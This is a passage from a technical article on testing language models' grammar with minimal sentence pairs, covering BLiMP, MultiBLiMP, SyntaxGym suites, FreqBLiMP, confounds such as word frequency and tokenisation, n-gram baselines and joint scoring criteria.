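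A minimal pair can test a rule only if breaking the rule makes the string ungrammatical on every reading. BLiMP tests the rule that a reflexive needs a nearby antecedent: "Carlos said that Lori helped him" is fine, but "\*Carlos said that Lori helped himself" is not. A companion rule (Principle B, in Chomsky's numbering) forbids an ordinary pronoun from having its antecedent too close. In "Lori helped her", "her" can't be Lori. But the sentence is grammatical if "her" is someone else, so there is no ungrammatical string to put in a pair. Scope, another of Carnie's topics, has the same problem. "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that they read different ones, and comparing probabilities can't show which meaning a model has assigned.

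To generate the pairs, Warstadt and colleagues wrote a template for each paradigm that fixes the order of the phrases in both sentences. A script fills the template from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. Each entry has grammatical and semantic labels, so the script can, for instance, supply an object for a verb that needs one. Some templates leave much of the sentence open, such as the one for "The truck has clearly/\*ever tipped over", which allows any verb phrase. The script chooses a verb, adds whatever it requires, and uses the same verb phrase in both sentences.

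### Examples from textbooks and journals

Linguists have published thousands of contrasting sentences to support their theories, and a test can use these directly. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) recommends one such collection, LI-Adger. It has 519 types of sentence, 300 from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*, with eight plausible, hand-built sentences for each type. The types cover 255 phenomena, compared with BLiMP's 67 paradigms. One contrast is between "John tried to win" and "\*John tried himself to win".

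Published labels are not always reliable, though. One of the article's examples pairs "Sarah counted the change accurately" with "\*Sarah accurately counted the change", but people gave the two sentences nearly identical average ratings (1.23 and 1.21 standard deviations above the mean).

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged the sentences into 2,391 pairs and tested several versions of BERT, RoBERTa and BabyBERTa. These networks learn to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides, so the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities the model gave the hidden words. The models fell further short of people than they do on BLiMP. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two, scored with SLOR (the correction for length and word frequency), did about as well as the BabyBERTa models and nearly as well as a RoBERTa trained on 10 million words.

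Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also checked how consistent the ratings were within each sentence type. The eight sentences of a type share a structure but use different words, so someone judging structure should rate them similarly. People's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations within a type on average, while the neural models' scores varied by 0.45 to 0.55. The researchers concluded that the models' behavior does not look human.

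In 2025, Hu and colleagues replied that this study and others with loosely matched pairs risk underestimating what models know. As in the Cordelia example, a more probable message can outweigh a grammatical error. When differences in message favour the good and the bad sentence about equally often, they add noise and pull a competent model's accuracy down towards 50%.

The message-and-error framework also answers the consistency test well. That test compared scores for whole sentences, which should vary with the words even if a model knows the grammar perfectly. The word-counting model's results support this reading. Its raw scores varied by only 0.33, which is closer to the variation in people's scores than any neural network came, but nobody would say it understands structure better.

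The reply is less conclusive on accuracy. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues describe their pairs as matched in vocabulary, and the worst mismatch that Hu and colleagues quote, about apples and a submarine, comes from a larger pool of *Linguistic Inquiry* examples that includes a second study's materials. Some LI-Adger pairs are still only loosely matched. "\*Melissa seems that is happy" is grouped with "It seems that Melissa is happy" and "Melissa seems to be happy", and it differs from each by more than one word. But Hu and colleagues didn't rescore the disputed models on the closely matched pairs alone, so nobody knows how much of the gap the mismatches explain. The tested models were also small, so the results provide little evidence about the large models people use now.

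### Sentences from treebanks

A treebank is a collection of real sentences in which linguists have marked each word's grammatical features and its relation to other words. With that information, a program can find a verb and its subject, then change the verb's form to make the sentence ungrammatical. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) used this method to create about 128,000 pairs across 101 languages.

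The difficult step was establishing that the altered sentence is ungrammatical. In English, "\*The boys walks" breaks a rule, but in Turkish a plural subject can take a verb without the plural ending, and usually does. In the Turkish treebanks, only 16% of plural subjects that come before their verb have a plural verb, compared with 99% in Dutch. Jumelet and colleagues therefore computed how often subject and verb match for each combination of language, feature and word order. They discarded a pattern if the rate was significantly below 90%. They kept patterns with too little data to decide, and 14 of the 101 languages have only such patterns.

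From 1.4 million candidate pairs, they kept at most 100 for each combination of language and pattern. They favoured rare combinations of features so that the sample would include unusual verbs, long distances and distractors as well as easy cases.

To cover so many languages, MultiBLiMP tests only agreement between a subject and its verb or participle, in number, person and gender. Its method creates each error by swapping one form of a word for another, which doesn't work for islands or raising. The collection also has a disproportionate share of Indo-European languages, which have more treebanks and more of this kind of agreement.

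The best large models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both averaged 90.2%. They scored about 98% on the 10% of languages most common on the web, but only 81% and 78% on the least common 60%. Small models trained on a single language did significantly better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 39 of 70 languages, and significantly worse in 7. In English, the large models were close to 99%, so testing agreement in ordinary sentences can no longer distinguish between good models. A test of English has to include harder phenomena, and someone has to write the sentences for most of those.

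### Writing a suite

Gauthier and colleagues designed a standard file format for SyntaxGym test suites and a command-line tool that runs any suite written in that format. The format follows the layout of a psycholinguistic experiment.

Writing a test item starts with a rule and a prediction. Here the rule is number agreement across a distractor, and the prediction is that surprisal will be higher at the wrong verb than at the right one.

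Next, choose the conditions. This suite needs two, "match" and "mismatch", and they should differ only in the verb.

The test writer then cuts the sentence into regions. In SyntaxGym, a region is a string of any length, and joining the regions in order gives the sentence. The verb needs its own region because it is the critical region. A region can be empty, which is useful when one condition has more words than another. In a suite that compares "The child kicked in the chaos" with "The child who was kicked in the chaos", the words "who was" get a region that is empty in the shorter version, so the later regions have the same numbers in both versions.

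The prediction then becomes a formula. A region number and a condition name identify one stretch of text, so "(3;%mismatch%)" stands for the surprisal of region 3 in the "mismatch" condition. The complete file, with one item, looks like this:

```
{
  "meta": {"name": "Agreement across a phrase", "metric": "sum"},
  "region_meta": {"1": "Subject", "2": "Distractor phrase",
                  "3": "Verb", "4": "Ending"},
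  "predictions": [
    {"type": "formula",
     "formula": "(3;%mismatch%) > (3;%match%)"}
  ],
  "items": [
    {"item_number": 1,
     "conditions": [
       {"condition_name": "match",
        "regions": [
          {"region_number": 1, "content": "The keys"},
          {"region_number": 2, "content": "to the cabinet"},
          {"region_number": 3, "content": "are"},
          {"region_number": 4, "content": "on the table."}]},
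       {"condition_name": "mismatch",
        "regions": [
          {"region_number": 1, "content": "The keys"},
          {"region_number": 2, "content": "to the cabinet"},
          {"region_number": 3, "content": "is"},
          {"region_number": 4, "content": "on the table."}]}
     ]}
  ]
}
```

According to SyntaxGym's *Test suite JSON representation*, the setting "sum" adds up the surprisals of all the tokens in a region, and it is the only setting available. An asterisk in place of the region number gives the surprisal of the whole sentence, so changing "3" to "\*" in the formula switches the suite from region scoring to whole-sentence scoring. Formulas can also add and subtract surprisals, and can join several inequalities with "and" or "or". This suite would need a second inequality before anyone relied on it, because all its subjects are plural and a model that always preferred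 plural verbs would get a perfect score. The usual remedy is to add two conditions with singular subjects and require both inequalities to hold.

The remaining work is to write more items, each with new words in the same regions:

| Item | Subject | Distractor phrase | Match | Mismatch | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The letters | from the lawyer | look | looks | official. |
| 3 | The windows | of the shop | need | needs | cleaning. |
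| 4 | The roads | through the forest | seem | seems | safe. |

It is easy to write an item that doesn't test the rule. "The letters from the lawyer looked official" can't test subject-verb agreement because English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" have the same form in the singular and plural. "The group of tourists" is a poor subject because many speakers, especially in Britain, accept both "is" and "are" after it.

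Each phenomenon poses its own problems for writing test items. One of Hu and colleagues' long-distance suites needs a sentence that is bad because an object is missing, such as "I know that our uncle grabbed in front of the guests", so they used only verbs that require an object. With "ate" instead of "grabbed", the sentence would be fine and the item would count a correct prediction as an error. They couldn't fix a similar problem in the pseudo-cleft suites by rewording the items. "What the worker did was the plane" ought to be bad, but a reader can make sense of it by taking "did" to mean "fixed", so they chose a more lenient rule for passing.

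Once a suite exists, making a harder version takes little work. Hu and colleagues copied five of their suites and added words before the critical region, changing "the waters" to "the waters of the Atlantic Ocean", for example. The extra words don't change which version of the sentence is right, so a drop in the score suggests that the model handles the structure less reliably over a longer stretch of text.

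### Twenty-five items or a thousand

The test suites of Hu and colleagues typically have 20 to 30 items each, so all 34 together have roughly as many items as a single BLiMP paradigm has pairs. In a suite of 25, each item is worth four percentage points, so a few unlucky word choices can change the result. Warstadt and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs per paradigm to keep this noise small.

A thousand pairs generated from one template vary the words much more than the structure, so they are not 1,000 independent tests of a rule. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that in four of BLiMP's six paradigms for subject-verb agreement, the verb comes right after its subject, and in the other two, the subject is always the first noun. More sentences from the same templates would not show whether a model makes the verb agree with the subject or just with the first noun. LI-Adger instead covers hundreds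 of sentence types, with only eight sentences for each.

A small suite written by hand can have this problem too. Every item in the example above has the same structure, with the first noun as the subject. Hu and colleagues also used a template to generate their suites for reflexive pronouns. To avoid the problem, a writer has to vary the structure deliberately, for instance by opening some items with another phrase ("In the hall, the keys to the cabinet ...").

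Hand-written sentences are usually more natural than those generated by a script. BLiMP's script produced "Sam ran around some glaciers", and Zorro, a similar collection with a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children, includes a sentence beginning "the lie on the foot". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt that the effects of implausibility and ungrammaticality are simply additive, since implausibility can affect people's judgments even when they choose between two matched sentences. For models, the framework from the previous section supports Warstadt and colleagues, and the probabilities of paired sentences rose and fell together even in a deliberately implausible collection. But that evidence is about whole collections, and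 an odd sentence may still distort a model's results on a particular construction.

Generating test items with a program takes a lot of work to set up, but the collection is then easy to extend. Warstadt and colleagues first had to label more than 3,000 vocabulary entries, but they could reuse that vocabulary for every later paradigm. Writing 25 items for one phenomenon by hand is probably quicker, and it needs no programming.

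Language models now offer a third way to produce items. For BLiMP-NL, a Dutch collection, researchers wrote ten pairs per paradigm by hand, had ChatGPT generate 90 more sentences and checked those by hand, according to Jumelet and colleagues. Checking a sentence takes less time than inventing one, and a model asked for ordinary sentences is less likely than a template to produce implausible ones, such as a sentence about someone running around glaciers. But the model may well keep to the structure of the ten examples, so the person writing them still has to provide the variety.

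## Controlling for word frequency, plausibility and simple word-order rules

Two sentences can differ in more than their grammar, and any other difference may decide which one a model finds more probable. Suppose someone wrote this pair to test subject-verb agreement:

- The marmots near the barn exhale quietly.
- \*The dogs near the barn barks.

Almost any language model would assign the second sentence a higher probability, even if it had learned agreement perfectly. The table uses invented numbers to break down the difference in surprisal. In a real model these effects overlap, and nobody could separate them this neatly.

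| Difference | Extra surprisal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "Marmots" is a rarer word than "dogs" | Good sentence, 8 bits | Use the same nouns in both sentences |
| "Dogs" and "bark" often occur together | Good sentence, 3 bits | Choose a verb that goes with any noun |
| People rarely write about marmots breathing | Good sentence, 2 bits | Describe the same event in both |
| "Quietly" is an extra word | Good sentence, 6 bits | Keep the number of words equal, or compare one region |
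| The model splits "marmots" into three tokens | Good sentence, 1 bit | Use words that are single tokens |
| "Barks" doesn't agree with "dogs" | Bad sentence, 7 bits | None, since this is the point of the test |

The irrelevant differences add 20 bits to the good sentence and the agreement error adds only 7 to the bad one, so the model fails by 13 bits. The same differences can also let a model pass even if it has learned nothing about agreement. In "The dogs near the barn bark" and "\*The marmots near the barn exhales quietly", the 20 bits are added to the bad sentence instead.

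### Repairing the pair

A better pair is "The dogs near the barn look hungry" and "\*The dogs near the barn looks hungry". Both sentences have the same nouns. The suite still needs singular subjects, because "look" is more common than "looks". Alternatively, the writer can keep the verb and change the subject.

A model trained on many examples of "dogs bark" may prefer "bark" to "barks" after "dogs" without having a rule that extends to other nouns and verbs. Replacing "bark" with a verb that goes with almost any subject, such as "look", "seem" or "need", avoids the familiar phrase.

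Plausibility cancels in the new pair because both sentences are about hungry dogs, as the message-and-error framework requires. It is harder to cancel when the rule concerns the verb itself. BLiMP tests which verbs take an object with pairs such as "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "\*Rose wasn't boasting Mark", but disturbing someone is a different event from boasting. Warstadt and colleagues' argument that oddness cancels within a pair therefore holds only if the two sentences share their content words. A writer can balance such a pair by using each verb in both patterns, as in "Rose disturbed/\*boasted Mark" and "Rose boasted/\*disturbed", so that each verb is grammatical once and ungrammatical once.

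Every extra word adds surprisal, so the longer sentence is usually at a disadvantage. Warstadt and colleagues gave the two sentences in each BLiMP pair the same length, but they measured length in vocabulary-list entries, and "visit" and "drop by" each count as one. Some pairs therefore differ by a word, though this generally doesn't favour either the good or the bad sentences. Some grammatical rules can't be tested with sentences of equal length. For example, leaving out an object always shortens a sentence. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing surprisal only at a region that both versions share.

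Another option is to divide each sentence's log probability by its length. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad collection of tests, counts a BLiMP pair as correct if the good sentence has the higher log probability per token. This can introduce errors. Suppose the good sentence has 28 bits of surprisal over 5 tokens and the bad one has 30 bits over 6. The good sentence is four times as probable, but the pair is counted as wrong because the good sentence averages 5.6 bits per token and the bad one only 5. This can happen whenever the wrong form of a word has an extra token, because the second half of a word is usually easy to predict from the first.

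Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, prove that how a word is split would not affect its total probability in a model that matched its training distribution perfectly. They then measure the effect in real models, using the way common tokenisers (the programs that split text) build a vocabulary. These tokenisers add word pieces one by one, in ranked order, and stop at an arbitrary vocabulary size. The pieces just before the cutoff resemble those just after it, except that only the earlier ones become tokens.

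In models with 850 million parameters, a string kept as one token got about 2.7 times as much probability as it would have if split in two. This difference of 1.4 bits is enough to change which sentence in a minimal pair scores higher when their probabilities are close. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, the factor reached 17, or about 4 bits.

The number of tokens in a sentence can bias different models in opposite directions. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) compared the token counts of sentences that several models preferred and rejected. BERT and a similar network, XLM, tended to reject the sentence with more tokens, but GPT-2 tended to prefer it. Each model family has its own tokeniser, so a test writer has to check the token counts of the critical words separately for every model.

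### The same tests with rarer words

Even when the two sentences in a pair have matched words, the result may not hold for other words, and BLiMP mostly uses common ones. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) regenerates all 67 BLiMP paradigms in three versions, with common, rare and very rare words.

White and Arase measured frequency on the Zipf scale, where a word that occurs once per million words scores 3 and each additional point means a tenfold increase in frequency. Their common words score between 3.5 and 5.5, rare words between 2.4 and 3.2, and very rare words between 1.2 and 2.2. The median very rare word is about 160 times rarer than the median common one. They replaced only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and generated 1,000 pairs per paradigm for each version. They drew on dictionaries and other databases to find enough rare words that fit BLiMP's templates. The very rare version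 uses about 15,000 different words, compared with 2,600 in the original.

As words became rarer, the grammatical sentences became steadily less probable in all seven models tested. The log probability per word fell by 2.58 on average between the most and the least frequent groups of sentences. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, each word became about 13 times less probable. Accuracy hardly changed:

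| Model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% |

The losses ranged from 0.6 points for the smaller Qwen2.5 to 2.6 points for the larger Gemma 4. This is good evidence that pairing controls for word frequency. Rare words lower the probability of both sentences by similar amounts, so the same sentence usually remains the more probable one.

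The small average change hides large changes in both directions. These figures are averages over the seven models:

| Contrast | Example | Common words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs that allow a passive | These enterprisers were lugged/\*lolled by the gasman | 80.4% | 65.8% |
| Gender of reflexive pronouns | Every opa isn't slicing himself/\*itself | 97.4% | 90.1% |
| Determiner-noun agreement (8 paradigms) | The jockeys antagonize this/\*these reformist | 92.5% | 93.2% |
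| Subject-verb agreement across a relative clause | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes/\*chafe | 66.3% | 74.7% |

The losses are concentrated in sentences that test a fact about a particular word. Rejecting "lolled by the gasman" requires knowing that "loll" doesn't take an object, which a model can learn only from the few training sentences that contain "loll". Another example is the fact that an "opa" is a grandfather. Agreement requires less knowledge of the particular word, because the ending of "reformist" shows that it is singular.

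The improvement in the last row probably comes from removing misleading phrases. One of the common-word items is "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has/\*have incorporated some takeovers". "Sergeants have" is a natural sequence, which makes the model more likely to choose the wrong verb. In the very rare version, "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has/\*have whopped some galangals", "zombis have" is much less familiar. Putting a relative clause between subject and verb lowered the models' accuracy by a median of 24 points with common words and 17 with very rare ones.

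White and Arase also checked whether people could judge the sentences. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 paradigms. In the eight paradigms where the models did worse with rarer words, the speakers, when they made a choice, picked the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. The share of pairs they couldn't decide on rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, most often because they didn't know the words. In three paradigms where the models had been stable, the speakers stayed near 98%.

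Some of the models' losses therefore come from pairs that fluent speakers can't judge reliably either. One such pair contrasts "Those zoologists congeal", which is grammatical but absurd, with "\*Those zoologists assail", which only lacks an object. On the eight declining paradigms, the models lost 6.7 points when asked directly about each sentence. Keeping only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended reduced the loss to 4.2 points.

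Longer token sequences don't explain the decline. The very rare sentences averaged 14 tokens and the common ones fewer than 10, but when White and Arase compared items of nearly equal token length, the average decline grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. Familiar phrases also explain little of the models' success. White and Arase looked up pairs of linked words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred in the corpus rose from 9% in the original BLiMP to 86% in the very rare version, while accuracy fell by only 3.7 points.

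More than half of that drop came from regenerating the sentences, before the words became any rarer. Six of the seven models did worse on the common-word version than on the original BLiMP, although the words in both are about equally common. The median loss was 1.6 points, and making the words 160 times rarer caused a further median loss of the same size. A difference of a point or two between two models on a template-built test may therefore depend on which words the script happened to draw.

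FreqBLiMP has a frequency confound of its own in a few paradigms. One paradigm contrasts adjectives like "tedious", as in "All girls are tedious to treasure", with adjectives like "supposed", which would be wrong there. English has too few rare adjectives of the second kind, so White and Arase filled the gaps with more common ones. The good sentences therefore got rarer adjectives than the bad ones, and accuracy fell from 46.8% to 22.4%. In the paradigm with the roles reversed, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 89.7%. White and Arase advise caution about these results, since models that simply favoured the more common adjective would be expected to show the same opposite changes.

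The scoring method also changed some conclusions. Besides comparing sentence probabilities, White and Arase asked whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and checked which sentence in the pair got the higher probability of "Yes". On pairs like "Shysters thieve/\*chasten", which test whether a verb can do without an object, accuracy by sentence probability was 66.6% with common words and 65.0% with rare ones. With the yes-or-no question, it fell from 87.0% to 72.6%. Comparing sentence probabilities obscured the effect of rare words because accuracy was already poor with common ones.

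The question consistently worked better than sentence probability for models trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained Gemma 4 31B averaged 58.9% with sentence probability and 88.3% with the question. But the smallest Gemma 4, without that training, scored only 52.9% with the question. Neither method is reliable for every model, so it makes sense to run both where possible.

### Results depend on which verbs are tested

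Word choice was already a concern with earlier models. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) pointed out that agreement tests used only a handful of verbs, so a model that handled just those verbs could get a perfect score. Marvin and Linzen had already found that their networks got "be" right more often than "swim".

Newman and colleagues kept the beginnings of existing test sentences and tried them with many more verbs. They collected 3,562 and kept those whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens, which left 1,265 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They then computed two new scores. One is the share of verbs for which the model prefers the right form, with every verb counting equally. The other weights verbs by how likely the model is to use them:

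(total probability of the right forms) / (total probability of the right and wrong forms)

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 40%, "is" 10%, "exist" 5% and "exists" 10%. A test with only the verb "be" scores the model at 100%. Counting both verbs equally gives 50%, because the model rates "exists" as more probable than "exist". The weighted score is 45/65, or 69%, which is the chance that the verb is right when the model produces one of these four forms.

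For GPT-2 XL, the results were:

| Construction | Hand-picked verbs | All verbs equally | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 100% | 86% | 90% |
| In a clause after a verb like "said" | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| Across an object relative clause | 99% | 89% | 95% |
| BLiMP agreement pairs | 91% | 75% | 82% |

The hand-picked verbs made GPT-2 XL look more consistent than it was. Newman and colleagues found that models were generally worse at agreement with verbs to which they assigned low probability, with scores up to 40% lower. A model can therefore write mostly grammatical text without applying the rule to every verb in its vocabulary. Some of GPT-2's apparent errors may be valid continuations, though, because it predicts each word only from the words before it. After "The officer", it may assign probability to "experience"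 as a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". This ambiguity can't explain the 20-point drop when a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb.

These results seem to conflict with FreqBLiMP, in which agreement accuracy held up with very rare words. But a verb can be unlikely in a sentence without being rare. Newman and colleagues put every verb into every sentence, including common verbs that made no sense there, while White and Arase chose rare words that fitted their templates. White and Arase's models were also newer and mostly much larger. Nobody has run both tests on the same models, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

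Varying the words is also important when researchers look inside a network. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, searched for the components that connect a question word to the gap it leaves. They used several critical words to avoid finding a component that responds to only one of them, then tested again with a separate vocabulary. A method that had to be trained on examples gave unstable results on the new vocabulary, while one that needed no training gave consistent results. For negative polarity items, they could use only "any" and "ever" because no others fit all eight of their sentence types.

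### What a five-word window can solve

Even when the words are matched, a model may pass by using a simple pattern instead of the intended rule. One way to check is to run an n-gram model on the same items. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the four words before the verb are "keys to the cabinet", so the model can choose correctly if that phrase and verb appeared together often enough in its training data. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", "keys" is no longer among the previous four words. The model therefore chooses the same verb whether the subject is "The keys" or "The key", and if the test contains both versions of each sentence, it gets exactly half of the items right.

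The n-gram model that scored 61.2% on BLiMP was a 5-gram trained on about 3 billion tokens of news text. Its average includes scores of 79.5% on irregular verb forms, 71.9% on argument structure and 36.9% on ellipsis. A score far above 50% means that a model can succeed on those pairs with little or no knowledge of sentence structure. When the score is far below 50%, the nearby words favour the wrong sentence, so a model that does well must be using other information.

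The 5-gram's 60.3% on subject-verb agreement averages its scores in these two situations. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that the 5-gram was only slightly behind the neural networks in the four paradigms where the verb directly follows its subject. It scored far below chance in the two paradigms with distractors, which are the only ones that can show that a model has learned a relation between distant words.

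Even in those two, the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would always work. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues didn't test that rule. The rules they tested there were cruder, such as choosing the longer sentence, and scored between 50% and 56%.

They also trained two 5-gram models on the same transcripts of speech to children as BabyBERTa, a small neural network. One counted sequences of words and the other sequences of word classes, such as noun and verb. According to the article's text, one or the other beat BabyBERTa on 21 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, but its summary table gives 23. The detailed results support the table, because they list only 65 paradigms and a 5-gram model already wins 22 of those.

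Only some of these 22 wins show that a paradigm is easy. In ten, the better 5-gram model scored above 80%, so a short window is enough. In four, it scored below 50% and won only because BabyBERTa did worse. Taking the better of two 5-gram models for each paradigm also gives the simple method an extra chance to win. On average, BabyBERTa scored 60.7%, the word model 50.7% and the word-class model 37.9%. The comparison is better evidence of BabyBERTa's weakness than of how much of BLiMP a stronger model could solve using a short window.

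For each paradigm, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also wrote a rule that ignores sentence structure, such as "choose the shorter sentence" or "choose the one without 'ever'". The rules averaged 84% accuracy on BLiMP and were always right on 14 of its paradigms. On Zorro, a similar collection with simpler vocabulary, they averaged 94%. One set of Zorro pairs can be solved by choosing the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the".

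This shows how little the sentences in a paradigm vary, but a language model couldn't use these rules as freely as Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, who knew which sentences were right and could write a new rule for every paradigm. Some of their rules contradict each other. The rule is to avoid the question word in pairs like "Brett knew that/\*what many waiters find the keys", but to choose it in pairs like "Brett knew what/\*that many waiters find". A model that always prefers the same word passes one set and fails the other.

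That is roughly what happened in the common-word version of FreqBLiMP. The seven models averaged 96.0% on the pairs that need "that" and 24.7% on the pairs that need a question word. Either figure alone would be misleading. The models may still penalize the missing object of "find" in "\*Brett knew that many waiters find", but whole-sentence scoring also counts how much more probability they give "that" than a question word after "knew".

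Recent work suggests also using the n-gram model to sort the items. For *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) altered natural sentences to make 12,866 pairs that test negative polarity items and related words in 33 languages. Their 5-gram models averaged 63% accuracy. Twelve multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that the 5-gram models got right and 87.7% on the rest. This difference shrank with model size, from 13.1 points for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 2.8 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

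Güven and colleagues conclude that n-gram baselines should be standard in this kind of research, and running one takes so little compute that it is hard to disagree. Their division of the pairs is only approximate, though. A 5-gram model that could solve a quarter of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also score about 63%, and more than half of its correct answers would be luck. The true gap between pairs that a short window can solve and pairs that it can't may therefore be larger than they report.

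### Distractors and added modifiers

If a 5-gram model scores at chance, a model that passes must be using information from outside a five-word window. The leftmost-noun rule also reaches beyond that window, so a near-chance n-gram score doesn't show that a test requires syntactic representations, although Marvin and Linzen took their n-gram model's results as a sign that theirs does. To rule out a particular shortcut, a test needs items for which that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

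A distractor controls for rules based on nearby words, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun. The negative polarity suites of Hu and colleagues use "no" as a distractor in sentences like "\*The managers that respected no guard have had any luck". A model that accepts "any" whenever a negation appears earlier in the sentence will get these wrong.

If a distractor often appears with the wrong verb, as in "sergeants have", a failure may reflect how common that phrase is more than a missing grammatical rule. The test writer can vary the distractors or check in a corpus how often each one occurs with the verb.

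Hu and colleagues made harder versions of five of their test suites by putting a modifier between the related words, as in "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated". How much this lowered the score depended on the type of network. Among the models they trained, a recurrent neural network grammar, which learns to predict a sentence's tree structure along with its words, was more stable than the ordered-neurons LSTM, whose design favours nested structure but which isn't trained on trees. GPT-2 XL was nearly perfect on the original versions of these five suites, and the modifiers didn't affect its performance.

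GPT-2 XL's result rules out explanations based on a short, fixed distance, but not associations between words, which can work over long distances. "Artist" may make "painted" more likely as the next verb even with "who lived long ago" in between, and that association alone would favour the right order of the two verbs.

Adding a modifier doesn't rule out simple word-order rules either, because it moves words apart without changing their order. In Hu and colleagues' suites for agreement and reflexive pronouns, the noun that the verb or pronoun must agree with is always the first noun in the sentence. In their suites for "any" and "ever", the first word of the sentence, "no" or "the", always determines whether "any" or "ever" is allowed. A model could pass all of these suites by relying on how the sentence begins. None of the five suites with modifier versions covers these phenomena, but adding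 modifiers wouldn't have ruled out this strategy.

Constructions in which the verb's subject is not the first noun help rule out simple word-order rules. In "The farmer that the parents love/\*loves swims", agreeing with the leftmost noun gives the wrong form of "love", but agreeing with the nearest noun gives the right one. The nearest noun can give the wrong form when the verb follows the same kind of clause, as "swims" does here. In Newman and colleagues' tests with hand-picked verbs, GPT-2 XL scored 98% on the first construction and 99% on the second, and neither rule alone would produce both scores.

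Both rules can also fail on a single sentence, such as "The lawyer said that the keys to the cabinet are/\*is missing". The first noun and the nearest noun are both singular, but the verb has to be plural. "Agree with the second noun" would still work, so the suite also needs sentences in which the subject is the first or third noun.

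## Scoring agreement with four sentences

To tell agreement apart from a general preference for one verb form, Hu and colleagues put each set of words in their agreement suites into four sentences. In this example, all four end with "many people":

| | "knows" | "know" |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | The farmer near the clerks knows ... | \*The farmer near the clerks know ... |
| Plural subject | \*The farmers near the clerk knows ... | The farmers near the clerk know ... |

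This is a 2x2 design. It crosses two factors, the number of the subject and the form of the verb. The other noun is a distractor whose number is always the opposite of the subject's, so it doesn't count as a third factor. An item passes only if the model prefers the right form after both subjects:

P(knows | The farmer near the clerks) > P(know | The farmer near the clerks)

P(know | The farmers near the clerk) > P(knows | The farmers near the clerk)

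A rule that requires two or more inequalities to hold together is a joint criterion. The documentation of SyntaxGym uses the same four sentences as its running example. With the verb in region 3, and condition names that give the subject's number and the verb, the prediction in the suite's file would be:

```
((3;%sing_know%) > (3;%sing_knows%)) & ((3;%plural_knows%) > (3;%plural_know%))
```

The formula compares surprisals, so the wrong form has to have the higher value.

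### Models that favour one form

Suppose a model gives "know" twice the probability of "knows" after every subject, singular or plural. It is right after every plural subject and wrong after every singular one, so its pair accuracy is 50%. It passes no items, because each item has one subject of each kind and the model gets the singular one wrong. A model that always gives "knows" the higher probability gets the same two scores.

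A model that guesses at random also has a pair accuracy of about 50%, but it passes about a quarter of the items. Unlike pair accuracy, the joint criterion therefore distinguishes a model that guesses from one with a fixed preference.

The appendix to the study by Hu and colleagues is misleading on this point. It gives 25% as the chance level for the joint criterion and adds that a baseline would score 50% if it ignored the context but gave the two verb forms different probabilities. That baseline would score 50% if each pair counted separately, but it scores 0% under the joint criterion.

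Real models do have such preferences. The LSTM that Marvin and Linzen tested was at chance on agreement across an object relative clause, but their breakdown by the number of each noun shows that it wasn't guessing:

| Sentence | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes laughs/\*laugh | 83% | 96% |
| The author that the ministers like laughs/\*laugh | 51% | 90% |
| The authors that the minister likes laugh/\*laughs | 18% | 77% |
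| The authors that the ministers like laugh/\*laughs | 50% | 80% |

The LSTM averaged 67% with singular subjects and 34% with plural ones, so it was biased towards singular verbs. It was also biased towards verbs that agreed with the nearer noun, since it did about twice as well when the two nouns matched in number as when they differed. Hu and colleagues' design uses only combinations in which the nouns differ, and the LSTM could have passed at most 18% of those items, because passing an item requires getting both of its pairs right.

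Such preferences are strongest early in training. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested small models (14 million to 410 million parameters) at many points during training. They used ten training runs for each size and scored every combination of subject and distractor separately.

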